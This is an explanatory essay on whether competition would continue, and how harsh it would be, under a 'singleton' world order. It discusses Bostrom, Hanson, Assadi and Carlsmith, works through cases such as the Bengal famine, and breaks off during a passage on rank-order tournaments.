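# Competition inside a singleton: why a world order without rivals need not be peaceful or gentle

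## What a singleton is, and where competition can occur in one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose short paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) is still the standard account, and it appears mostly in writing about the long-run future of civilisation. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship or a machine. It has no outside rivals to arm against or be overtaken by, but competition can still occur inside it. Some people who worry about where competition is taking the world have hoped for a singleton because they expect the lack of outside rivals to end competition.

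A singleton has no competition between top-level powers, since only one such power exists. But people presumably still live under it, along with their firms, parties, provinces and churches, and they may want things that they cannot all have. Calling a world order a singleton doesn't settle whether their contests die down, continue mildly or turn vicious.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with a single agency at the top. By his definition, this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

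A singleton has both of these abilities but can leave them unused. It could set every tax rate on Earth but might set very few. It could stop any coup, but it need not stop two bakeries on the same street from trying to ruin each other, because neither threatens its supremacy. The definition therefore excludes only internal contests in which a challenger might bring down the top agency.

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human mind, could also be a singleton if it were so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So could a "transcending upload", a human mind that someone copies into a computer and enhances to superintelligence, and that then takes over the world.

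Some of the examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in his broad sense. Or suppose a moral code spreads that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor each other well enough to enforce it, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards goals, it too is a singleton. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, similarly requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

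A world government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach, because they would be potential rivals. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long run, Assadi similarly defines a "world" government as one that covers all of human civilisation, including any places in space that humans or their successors control. Assadi also cites the researcher Lukas Finnveden's point that the problem of competition returns each time civilisations from different planets meet. A world order could therefore have no rivals for a very long time and then acquire some.

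The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than not, partly because human organisation has grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies.

### One agency at the top, many agents below

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton would do. A machine singleton might guarantee security and do little else, so unobtrusively that people would hardly notice it from day to day. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* also allows for diversity among the inhabitants, but only within strict limits. It also mentions that a singleton might obliterate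 the civilisation it has taken over, which would leave no inhabitants to compete.

As early as 1998, Bostrom wrote in a mailing-list message titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that the idea did not imply unity of mind, and that a singleton could contain lots of independent minds. The economist Robin Hanson had described a Darwinian race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have used. In the same message, Bostrom made the stronger claim that such a race was incompatible with the singleton hypothesis, because it would be globally wasteful and the concept had "more to do with global efficiency".

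That would settle a good deal by definition. If a singleton is efficient by definition, no hugely wasteful contest can take place inside one, and anybody who describes such a contest has simply described something else. The 2005 paper is more careful. There the one property that all singletons share is "the ability to solve global coordination problems", which are situations where everyone would gain from joint restraint but nobody has reason to hold back alone. An agency can have that ability and not use it, out of indifference, say, or because its rulers profit from the contest. (Even in 1998 Bostrom left open what the efficiency was *for*. A singleton whose goal was to stage contests could presumably stage them very efficiently.)

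A singleton might also want some internal competition. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one could use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity, if that served its goals. These search methods generate many variants, keep the ones that score best, and vary those again. Competition might also guard against bad government. When a state today stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or invade, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this hazard by maintaining "an internal ecology of different societies". He leaves open how far those societies would compete, but they could hardly provide the checks that rival states do without some comparison between them and some chance for people to leave one for another.

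### External and internal competition

External competition is rivalry between a world order's top-level agency and independent powers outside it. Internal competition is rivalry among the people, groups, organisations or other agents living under one top-level agency. A multipolar world, which has two or more independent powers at the highest level, contains both kinds, but a singleton can contain only the internal kind. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) uses similar terms. Its singleton lacks "external competitors" but has an "internal ecology of agents", whose development Bostrom hopes the singleton could steer.

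Whether competition is internal or external depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose a country has two shipyards and a neighbour it distrusts. The yards bid against each other for naval contracts, which is competition internal to the country. The country and its neighbour build warships against each other and quarrel over a fishing ground, which is external competition. Now suppose a world state absorbs both countries and turns their governments into provincial administrations. The two administrations may go on quarrelling over the same fishing ground, and may start competing for factories and taxpayers as well. The quarrel is now internal, although the parties to it are the same. If one draws the boundary around a single shipyard instead, the other yard is an external rival, and the internal competition is among the yard's own managers for promotion.

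The world state adds an authority above both parties with the power to stop them. It will probably stop the warships, since armed provinces could threaten its supremacy. It may settle the fishing quarrel, ignore it, or use it to keep two troublesome provinces busy with each other.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether competition is internal or external. Assadi gives the example of the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), when it is unclear whether the country was one state or many. A contest between New York and Virginia was external if sovereignty lay with the states and internal if it lay with the union. People would argue over whether a worldwide confederation of this kind was a world government.

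Hanson observes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that governments have usually faced competition at larger scales and used it at smaller ones. In *Managed Competition or Competing Managers?*, on the same blog, he describes how referees and regulators manage contests, while managers themselves compete for jobs, customers or votes. He notes that all these layers must sit inside some outermost system, which must be competition, management, or an awkward mix of the two. In a singleton the outermost layer is management, but that doesn't determine what the inner layers are like.

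The blog post *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (Technically Exists, 2018) defines a highest-level agency as one that is not part of a larger agency in the way that a cell is part of an animal. A singleton is then the only highest-level agency in its world, and all other agencies are parts of it. Tomasik (2013) points out in *The Future of Darwinism* that cells mostly carry out instructions from their shared DNA, but human societies have Darwinian conflict inside them, in markets, political contests and the pursuit of status. These conflicts also drive the policies that states adopt. A person or firm can therefore be part of a larger agency and still fight the other parts, and fight over what the larger agency will do.

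In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Businesses can still compete for customers, and politicians for votes, in a future that people did choose. Assadi distinguishes competition that some actor set up for a purpose from competition that grew out of uncoordinated actions with no coherent purpose. Competition inside a singleton can be of either kind. A singleton might carefully design a market but neglect an unplanned scramble for land or status. Assadi therefore treats a world government as making escape from competitive pressure possible but not guaranteed.

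### Ecology and selection

"Ecology" here means a set of types that exist alongside each other, draw on some of the same resources and affect each other's numbers. The types may be species, firms, religions or versions of a computer program. Selection is the process by which types that survive longer, copy themselves faster or gain resources faster come to make up more of the population.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Arthur (2026) restates in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in whatever made the parents successful. When all three hold, the make-up of the population changes, whether or not anybody wants it to.

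Suppose that some firms reinvest all their profits and grow by 2 per cent a year, while others spend part of their profits on making work pleasant and grow by 1 per cent, and that new firms copy the habits of the firms they spring from. If the thrifty firms begin with 1 per cent of the economy, they will have half of it after about 470 years, and 99 per cent after about another 470. This happens without any firm attacking another. As long as the economy has room to grow, the pleasant firms keep growing too, even as their share of it shrinks.

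But when land, energy or customers run short, one type gains at another's expense, and the slower type starts to shrink. Tomasik describes how, in biology, when space and energy are limited, the organisms that are better at taking what they need to copy themselves become more common. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. A type can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

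None of Lewontin's conditions concerns government, so a population under one government can meet them as easily as a population under two hundred. A government can change which types do well, for instance by taxing the thrifty firms, and Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on that power. But the government has to use that power, because having no foreign rivals does not by itself make the inhabitants alike or stop some of them from multiplying faster than others.

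Selection might also act on the singleton itself, even though it is a population of one. The usual view is that it couldn't, because there would be nothing to select between, but Arthur disagrees. Someone trying to set a combination lock with 23 letter wheels to a target phrase would need about ten trillion trillion years if they spun all the wheels at random once a second, but only about ten minutes if they kept each correct letter as it turned up, even with just one lock. Arthur's conditions for this kind of selection are that an entity's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation isn't so fast that it wipes out earlier gains. Arthur's examples include a quaking aspen grove that has persisted for thousands of years by cloning itself, and the regulation of the Earth's environment by living things. Applying these conditions to a political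 order is speculative, but a singleton whose laws drifted over millennia might end up with the laws that were hardest to repeal, whether or not anyone preferred them.

### Strict and weak singletons

The first of Bostrom's two powers, read literally, comes close to making a singleton permanent by definition. An agency that can prevent *any* threat to its existence will fall only by choice or by mistake. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a singleton might arise, likewise argues that an established singleton would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent, so "singletons are always stable".

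Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues from physics that probably nothing could have the first power in full. If the universe ends in heat death, a state in which no information processing can take place, no agency will survive it, whatever precautions it takes. Nor could any agency survive a collapse of the universe, or the decay of the vacuum into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. The objection is sound but easy to accommodate. By the blog's own definition, no agency can bring about a threat of this kind, so the power can be restricted to threats that come from other agents. A singleton with the restricted power would still be safe from rivals and rebels for as long as the universe could support it.

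Bostrom does not seem fully committed to the literal reading. Later in *What is a Singleton?* he says that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", which could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. He would not need these qualifications if stability were part of the definition. In the 2004 paper, too, Bostrom treats stability as an additional condition. To be assured of it, a singleton would need to have no external competitors and also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

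A weak singleton is a single top-level agency that has effective control now but no guarantee that its control will last. Assadi imagines a world government that rules for a million years, a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left to support life, and then dissolves into competing successor states. That government would be a great success by any ordinary political standard, but it would still be a weak singleton, and most of the future would come after it ended.

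Much of the disagreement about singletons and competition arises because some people mean the strict kind and others the weak kind. Someone who says that no faction could ever break a singleton apart may only be restating the strict definition, while someone who replies that every empire so far has fallen is talking about the weak kind, and the two need not disagree about any fact. Whether a weak singleton could make itself permanent is a hard empirical question. For now, the distinction matters mainly for what internal competition can do. In either kind it can reshape the population, and perhaps make life miserable for most of it, but only in a weak singleton can it also bring back rival powers.

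## What makes competition harsh

Chess leagues and civil wars are both competitions, so knowing only that a singleton contains competition tells us very little about life inside it. Competition is harsh, or "tooth-and-claw", when it deprives the losers of life, freedom or livelihood, or when it uses up most of what people are competing for. Three other features affect how easily a contest turns harsh, how long it lasts and how many people it draws in: the means contestants may use, whether winners carry their advantage into the next round, and whether people can decline to take part.

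### The scales of harshness

Sometimes the losers lose very little. The free-market economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Socialism* that people defeated in a fight die, whereas people "destroyed" in business only have to find another place in the economy. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, thought that bacteria lose even less, because they swap genes across a huge range of types and a strain that loses today may still contribute genetic material to a later winner. He saw something similar in corporations, which compete mainly over knowledge, since a firm can fail while its people's knowledge survives elsewhere.

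That is reassuring only if the people also have somewhere to go. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, considers a country that stops providing free health care and leaves people to buy insurance out of their wages. If there are fewer jobs than job-seekers, anyone who wins a job now puts somebody else's medical care at risk. The contest for jobs is the same, but losing it is now much worse. Althorpe (2025), in *Community through market competition*, argues that regulation can also turn a high-stakes market into a low-stakes one that people still take seriously.

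Competitors may use means ranging from price and persuasion to fraud and force. The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, reserved the word "competition" for peaceful attempts to gain control of advantages that other people also want, and called it "regulated" when its ends and means follow a set of rules. This report uses "competition" more broadly, because rivalry inside a singleton could also be violent. Weber stressed that there are no sharp boundaries between the kinds of conflict. Even war can follow conventions, as at the battle of Fontenoy, where a herald invited the English to fire first. But strict rules don't make a contest safe. Hussain points out that a tennis player needs only to keep returning the ball, while the rules of a duel may award victory to whoever deliberately kills the other.

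Contests also differ in how much they use up. Bostrom lists the losses from a general war for resources: spending on protection and weapons, casualties, collateral damage, and whatever the enemies could have achieved by working together. A contest can be very wasteful without violence. Bostrom also mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

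Competition can become harsh when winners carry power from one contest into the next, because small early leads can grow until the losers have no way back. A general who takes a town gains its grain, taxes and young men for the next battle, while a chess player who wins a game starts the next one with no extra pieces. If winners also make copies of themselves, the contest changes the population. Weber thought that luck decides many individual cases, but that any large contest will in the long run select people with the qualities it rewards, which might be strength, cunning, originality or "mere lung power".

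Finally, the harshness of competition depends on whether people can stay out of it. Hussain calls a set of rules "substantially engulfing" when it governs access to important goods and people cannot freely leave. A country's laws of property and employment are engulfing in this sense, unlike the rules of a casual tennis game. Hussain imagines a Roman emperor who throws two citizens into an arena with one exit and announces that only one man will leave. The emperor doesn't order anyone to fight, but each man has a very strong reason to reach the door first and to disregard what happens to the other. Drissen, in *Putting Yourself on the Line*, adds that engulfing contests do harm beyond the loss of the prize, through psychological strain, lost opportunities and estrangement. Being able to decline to compete matters more than usual inside a singleton, because nobody can emigrate to a country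 under a different top-level power.

### Five cases

| Case | What losers lose | Means | What the contest uses up | What winners carry forward | Can people decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess league | A title and some pride | Play within the rules | Evenings | A higher rating | Yes |
| Regulated market | Money, a job, sometimes a firm | Price, quality, persuasion | Some advertising and duplicated effort | Profits to reinvest | They can leave a trade, but most must earn a living |
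| Court full of plotting ministers | Office, property, sometimes life | Flattery, slander, fraud, the occasional arrest | Attention that the country needed | The ruler's ear and control of appointments | They can retire, if their rivals believe them |
| Famine under an orderly government | Life | Lawful purchase | Little of the food itself | Food, and sometimes land that the hungry had to sell | No |
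| Civil war | Life, freedom, home | Force and fraud | Much of the country | Territory, recruits, taxes | Rarely, except by fleeing |

The chess league is mild on every scale, the civil war is harsh on every scale, and the other three are mixed. A singleton could most easily tolerate those three. It would have an obvious motive to stop a civil war, but plotting ministers may pose no danger to it, and hungry people may be too weak to threaten it.

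The Bengal famine of 1943 shows that a contest can be peaceful and still lethal. According to the economist Amartya Sen, in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting. They had no legal claim to the food, and the authorities upheld the claims of those who did. Sen writes of a "fight for market command over food", in which one group can suffer because another is prospering. The buyers need not attack or rob anyone, but force still backs their claims, since anyone who tried to take the rice would have faced the police.

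The example doesn't depend on what caused the famine. *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (Bowbrick, 2020) rejects Sen's account of the cause, but even if Bengal had too little rice, people with money could still outbid people without it, and those who were outbid could starve without any breakdown of order.

Most of those buyers were presumably not trying to defeat anyone. Weber would probably have called this selection, his term for a struggle for advantage or survival in which people don't direct their actions against each other. He thought that some selection would continue even if all competition in his own sense ended. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1888), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued that as long as people multiplied without restraint, peace and industry would lead to a struggle among them as sharp as any in wartime. Britain then had 36 million people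 and grew food for less than half of them. Huxley thought that if foreign customers came to prefer another country's goods on a large scale, five or six million Britons would soon have nothing to eat, although both countries had only been making and selling goods.

Whether scarcity leads to a contest depends on the rules. Hussain describes two patients who each need a kidney when only one is available. A hospital could hold a lottery or have the patients play a tennis match for it. Either way, one patient goes without, but only the match lets each patient act to deprive the other of the kidney. The lottery is kinder in that it doesn't make the patients rivals, but it saves no more lives. Likewise, a government could abolish a lethal contest without reducing the number of deaths.

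### Contests that someone chose

Competition can arise without anyone wanting it. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The idea concerns whether the outcome was chosen, not how harsh it is, so the result could in principle be good. A future is evolutionary if the world stays significantly different from what the dominant actors would have made of it had they been able to choose before the competition began. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if those actors could have settled on it by bargaining.

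Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if humanity had had a way to choose, which it did not at the time.

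The spread of farming was emergent competition because it grew out of uncoordinated actions. An election is normally instituted competition because somebody set it up for a purpose. A future full of instituted contests need not be evolutionary.

Suppose the ruler of a singleton likes gladiator fights, so he builds an arena in every province, forces each town to supply fighters, and keeps the games going for ten thousand years. Fighters win by force, the losers die, and nobody can refuse to take part. This is about as harsh as competition gets, but the ruler set it up for a purpose, so by Assadi's test it doesn't make the future evolutionary.

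This world is not an evolutionary future under Assadi's fuller definition, which refers to the *dominant* actors. A dictatorship may have only one such actor, and here the dictator chose the games. The short definition could seem to include this world, because almost no one in it, least of all the gladiators, would have chosen them. A world can therefore avoid an evolutionary future and still be cruel.

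Emergent competition can be harmless. If all the parents in a town want their child's name to stand out a little, each generation might pick rarer names than the last, until the school register is full of names that no one would have considered a century earlier. Nobody planned or wanted this outcome, but it has caused little suffering.

A contest that a ruler sets up can also lead to others that no one planned. If the ruler promotes governors who put on good fights, the governors may start bidding for the best fighters, then kidnapping them from each other's provinces. A ruler who wanted four bouts a year could end up with a continent-wide trade in captives.

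### Losses that agreement can and cannot prevent

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two complaints about competition that people often conflate. One is that a contest can leave every participant worse off than they would be under some available alternative. The other is that it can favour agents with worse values, even if it wastes nothing.

Suppose two builders are racing for a territory that holds 100 units of fuel, which both want for making things. Each burns 30 units in the race, and they split the remaining 40, so each gets 20. If they had agreed to divide the territory beforehand, each would have had 50. An arms race is similar, since both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Both builders prefer the agreement to the race, so they race only because they have no way to reach one or can't trust each other to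 keep it.

Assadi describes war in similar terms. Two rational states that shared all the relevant information could agree on how likely each was to win and settle on terms that reflected those odds, without the death and destruction. States may still fight because they can't safely reveal what they know about their own strength, or because no one can enforce the bargain.

Agreement is much less useful against a contest that favours worse values. Good values can be a handicap in such a contest, because a well-meaning agent cannot always copy what a ruthless rival does to gain resources and then spend them on something better. Carlsmith's example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would get a coloniser to the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything, even just to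 turn it into paperclips, would refuse to burn it and would welcome a pact with its rivals that none of them do so. A locust would burn the galaxy and reach the next one sooner.

If a locust replaces one of the two builders, it doesn't count the fuel it burns as a loss, because burning fuel is what it wants. The remaining builder can propose a truce but has nothing to offer that would make the locust slow down. At best, the builder could stop racing and concede whatever the locust would have won anyway, which would save the builder 30 units of fuel but leave the locust as dominant as before.

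More ordinary handicaps can have the same effect. Someone who refuses to lie, or who has frail people to protect, can't copy a rival without those constraints. If such handicaps decide the contest, the remedy is to restrain the rival, but Carlsmith finds the power this requires frightening too. He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. Locusts that build spaceships and outwit competitors would need to be highly intelligent, and that kind of intelligence may bring consciousness.

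### Dying out and shrinking

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and the activities they value for their own sake, such as humour, art and friendship, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient. He worries that more efficient rivals could outcompete them, either by driving them to extinction or by shrinking their share of the population and its wealth.

Dying out is harsh by any standard, but a group's share can shrink without anyone being hurt. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 100 star systems and their rivals hold 10. The rivals then settle empty space until they have 9,900. The eudaemonic share has dropped from 91 per cent to 1 per cent, although the eudaemonic agents still hold all 100 of their systems. This contest is about as gentle as the chess league, except that the winners' lead compounds.

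A singleton could in principle make all its internal competition gentle and still, on Bostrom's view, waste most of the future. He regards this outcome as a disaster because the rivals would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something more worthwhile. The scales of harshness don't measure that loss.

Bostrom also doubts that the gentle version would last. Eudaemonic agents with 1 per cent of the wealth would depend on the restraint of those with the other 99, who might rob them or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. He allows, however, that the eudaemonic agents could have a smaller share of the world's resources but more in total, if robots with no feelings owned property and produced enough.

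## The argument that a singleton would end competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, under the heading "Only a singleton could control evolution", Bostrom argues that if competition were going to eliminate everything people care about, only a singleton could stop it. He does not conclude that a singleton *would* stop it, which is a much stronger claim and needs a good deal more support.

### Why one power can't hold back alone

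Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced minds, language and rising prosperity. He describes two scenarios in which it doesn't. In the first, people copy their minds into computers, and the copies find it cheaper to buy mental functions from specialists, starting with arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who still do their own thinking are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, and are gradually outcompeted. Eventually the economy may contain nobody who is conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but the ones who multiply are those who do only dull, repetitive, highly productive work.

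Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that evolution leads that way by default, or that it doesn't. He asks what people could do if it did.

Suppose one country resists by setting Fridays aside for music and friends, and its economy grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 3. A neighbour that started at the same size but works on Fridays will have an economy more than two and a half times as large after a century. The policy may work well inside the first country, but selection now acts on countries rather than people. The restrained country may shrink into insignificance, disappear, or go back to working on Fridays. It might even give up its Fridays at once, because its government foresees this. Bostrom adds that this could all happen quite quickly if the competitors are uploads, whose numbers might double in days.

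The exception is a policy that also makes the country as productive as it can be. Competition would favour that policy anyway, so nobody would need to protect it.

A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep Fridays free for as long as it liked. It would produce less but would not lose its position.

Bostrom also considers what might happen if nobody set up a singleton and the various powers fought over resources. Alliances in that war would probably include both agents that value art and friendship and agents that don't. Advanced minds might also be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so, which human politicians can't do. Some of the less efficient agents could then strike a good bargain with the eventual winners, who would be unable to break it. But an alliance that permanently enforces basic laws on all its members, with no rivals left outside,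 is already a kind of singleton. Bostrom argues that people could set one up without fighting the war first.

The word "only" may be slightly too strong. Assadi lists three things that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so the first two pose little problem for his claim, but the third might be a problem. If defence were much easier than attack, a country could keep taking Fridays off whatever its neighbours did. However, its defences would protect only what it already had, and its neighbours would still be first to reach unclaimed land or stars. A defensive advantage could therefore save the restrained country from conquest but not from a shrinking share of the whole, which Bostrom also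 counts as a disaster.

Even if "only" is right, it shows that a singleton is necessary for controlling evolution, not that one is sufficient. A singleton could have the power to control evolution and not use it. Bostrom writes that a singleton "could" protect the agents he cares about, and he treats which policies anyone should promote now as a separate question, partly because a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. That worry implies that he doesn't think every singleton would use its control kindly. Assadi likewise treats having at least one of his three conditions as necessary but not sufficient for escaping an evolutionary future.

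### The stronger argument

Other writers have been more hopeful about a singleton. LessWrong's entry on singletons suggests that a suitable one could restrain Darwinian pressures. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) named uncoordinated competition after the ancient god Moloch. The fear, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, is that anyone willing to trade some goodness for power is more likely to win. Alexander's solution was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

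Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, defended singletons in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). He imagined a future in which many agents could attack each other and no central authority upheld property rights. He expected them to spend huge amounts on defence and deterrence and to race one another for the resources of space, until most had turned into something like Carlsmith's locusts.

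It is a short step from these fears to a general argument that life under a singleton would be free of harsh competition. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. A singleton has no independent rivals.
2. So there is no selection among top-level powers, and the singleton loses nothing to rivals by adopting policies that make it less productive.
3. The singleton can solve coordination problems inside its domain.
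4. It can keep doing so.
5. It wants to end harsh competition among those who live under it.

Therefore, competition inside a singleton is mild or absent.

Premise 1 is true by definition, at least until the singleton meets aliens, and premise 2 follows from it. Premise 3 is the one property that Bostrom says all singletons share. His 2004 paper gives an example of such a problem. A million people might all want humour, art and friendship to survive into the distant future. Each knows their own contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and all three disappear. A singleton could make everyone pay into a fund. Premise 4 is much less secure, but we can assume for now that it is also true.

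Suppose the survivors of a terrible war set up a world government whose only task is to stop anyone from making war again. They give it overwhelming force and excellent surveillance. It has no rivals, it could end any contest on Earth within a week, and nothing will ever weaken it. In one dry province, a few families own all the wells. When the rains fail, they sell water to the highest bidders, and people who can't pay either die or sign themselves into bondage for water. The world government's police guard the wells because a riot might grow into a war. Premises 1 to 4 are all true of this world, but the competition for water is about as harsh as competition can be.

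This government could help but does not want to. The first four premises cover only what a singleton *can* do. For the conclusion about what actually happens to people to follow, somebody must also choose to use that ability. Premise 5 supplies that choice, which has to be fairly firm. A government might dislike what goes on at the wells and still do nothing, because it would dislike a quarrel with the owners more. Premise 5 must therefore mean that the singleton wants to end harsh competition more than it wants whatever it would have to give up.

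Premise 3 also covers less than it seems to, because the contest at the wells is not a coordination problem. The owners profit from the drought and would gain nothing from restraint. To help the thirsty, a government would have to take something from the owners, and the ability to solve coordination problems doesn't by itself give it the power to do that. Bostrom's singleton does have this power, because his definition also gives it effective control over the major features of its domain. But to use it, the government would have to side with the losers against the winners. That is harder to count on than its willingness to broker a deal that suits everybody, particularly if the winners chose the government.

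Premise 5 has some merit. Rulers often blame foreign rivals for their own harsh policies, and sometimes they are right. A government may want to shorten the working day but fear that factories abroad will undercut its own. Without foreign competitors, it could shorten the day. But a government that never wanted to do so, and kept its people healthy only because it needed them to fight, could then stop looking after their health.

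In a related post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers what would happen if government became much more competent. Societies that used their new abilities for adaptive ends, meaning ends that help a society survive and spread, would do far better than they do now, while those that used them for other ends would decline faster. Hanson is writing about survival, but the same reasoning seems to apply to kindness, because a government's aims matter more when it can act more freely.

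### Reasons to leave competition alone

A singleton might fail to end competition for reasons that are not cruel. Its founders may fear its power. One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* wrote that any government with absolute power "terrifies me absolutely", and preferred a future of contending powers with "lots of incidental casualties". If people who felt this way had to live under a singleton, they would presumably want it only to keep the peace and protect property. Others might want a minimal government because they think people have a right to compete and to bear the losses, or that officials who meddle usually make things worse.

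The unobtrusive singleton that Bostrom allows for is roughly of this kind. He suggests it could leave its inhabitants free to experiment because it could still step in later to protect its constitution if some development turned malignant. But it would be watching for threats to the constitution, and people dying of thirst beside a well may not be one. They go thirsty whether the founders have truly removed the government's power to interfere or the government has that power but declines on principle to use it. Premise 3 is false in the first case, and premise 5 is false in the second.

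A ruler may also keep competition as a way to learn what works. A ruler who doesn't know the best way to run a harbour can let forty harbours try different ways, and then copy the most successful. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which is a version of the same idea. Whether the search is harsh depends on what is discarded. Nobody suffers when a harbour throws out a bad timetable, but if the variants are towns or minds, discarding the failures could mean ruining or ending lives. A ruler who cared only about the answer would have little reason to search more gently.

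Even a well-meaning singleton would probably leave some fierce competition in place. Bostrom thinks many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless and some would be very useful, as other species are to human beings. He would have the singleton act only against those that shrink the total space available to eudaemonic agents, not reshape every niche in the economy to suit them. The rest could compete without restraint. This would do them no harm if they feel nothing, but the singleton would have to judge correctly whether they do.

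Another reason to keep competition, according to Hanson, is that large systems decay. In *Earth A Status Report*, a response to Alexander's essay, he argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for "system rot and suicide", and that systems of global governance may suffer from the same problems. On Overcoming Bias he worries that places with strong government and little competition would also have less cultural evolution to correct their mistakes, and so drift further into dysfunction.

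A singleton has no competition at the largest scale, so a ruler who took Hanson's warning seriously would have to rely on competition inside it. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might maintain varied societies as insurance against going wrong, and these could provide that competition. For the insurance to work, some badly run societies would have to fail, or at least do visibly worse than the others. A kind ruler could let the institutions fail and help the people move somewhere better, but a less kind one might think this spoils the test of those institutions, because people who know they will be rescued have less reason to reform them.

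Another commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* thought that struggle at least keeps agents' defences in good order. If a civilisation grew lazy and then met aliens or a rebellion, the commenter argued, its enemies would munch through it "as though it was made of marshmallow". A ruler who believed this might keep the provinces fighting as a military exercise. The worry has some merit if aliens are within reach, though regular drills would presumably provide much of the same preparation with fewer casualties.

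Indifference may be the simplest motive, because an indifferent ruler doesn't have to decide anything. The contest at the wells continues because nobody with the power to end it cares enough to do so. A machine singleton could be indifferent if its goals had nothing to do with the people living under it. Human rulers could be indifferent to beings they don't regard as people. Bostrom observes that nobody thinks it wrong to erase computer code, and that most of us would value a strange new kind of mind only if we thought it could have conscious experiences. In a future economy of uploads, rulers who saw the inhabitants as code might let millions of them compete for computing time and delete the losers without thinking that anything bad had happened.

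Some rulers might approve of the struggle. Bostrom suspects that some people still defer to the "natural order" or believe that might makes right. Carlsmith describes an extreme form of this attitude, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Land, in which people worship strength, competition and selection wherever they lead. He thinks very few people would go so far.

Bostrom and Carlsmith both have good answers to this view. Bostrom says that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be good. Carlsmith asks whether people who admire strength would still admire it if the strongest thing around were a self-replicating goo that was eating their mothers. But a ruler who holds this view can make premise 5 false even if the view is mistaken. People who gained control of the world by fighting may also be inclined to approve of fighting.

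### Contests as a way of managing people

A singleton might also have reasons to create competition where there was none. Somebody has to run the provinces, and the top agency may find it hard to tell how well each governor is doing. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed the same difficulty in a firm. If an employer can observe effort cheaply and reliably, it does best to pay for effort. If it can easily measure output, it can pay for output, as firms often do with salesmen. But sometimes ranking workers is much cheaper than measuring how much each one produced. The employer can then hold a rank-order tournament, in which it fixes the prizes in advance and gives the largest to whoever comes first.

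In the simplest version, two equally able workers compete. Each worker's output is the skill they have built up, at some cost, plus random luck. The worker with the higher output gets a prize W₁ and the other gets a smaller prize W₂, regardless of the margin between them.

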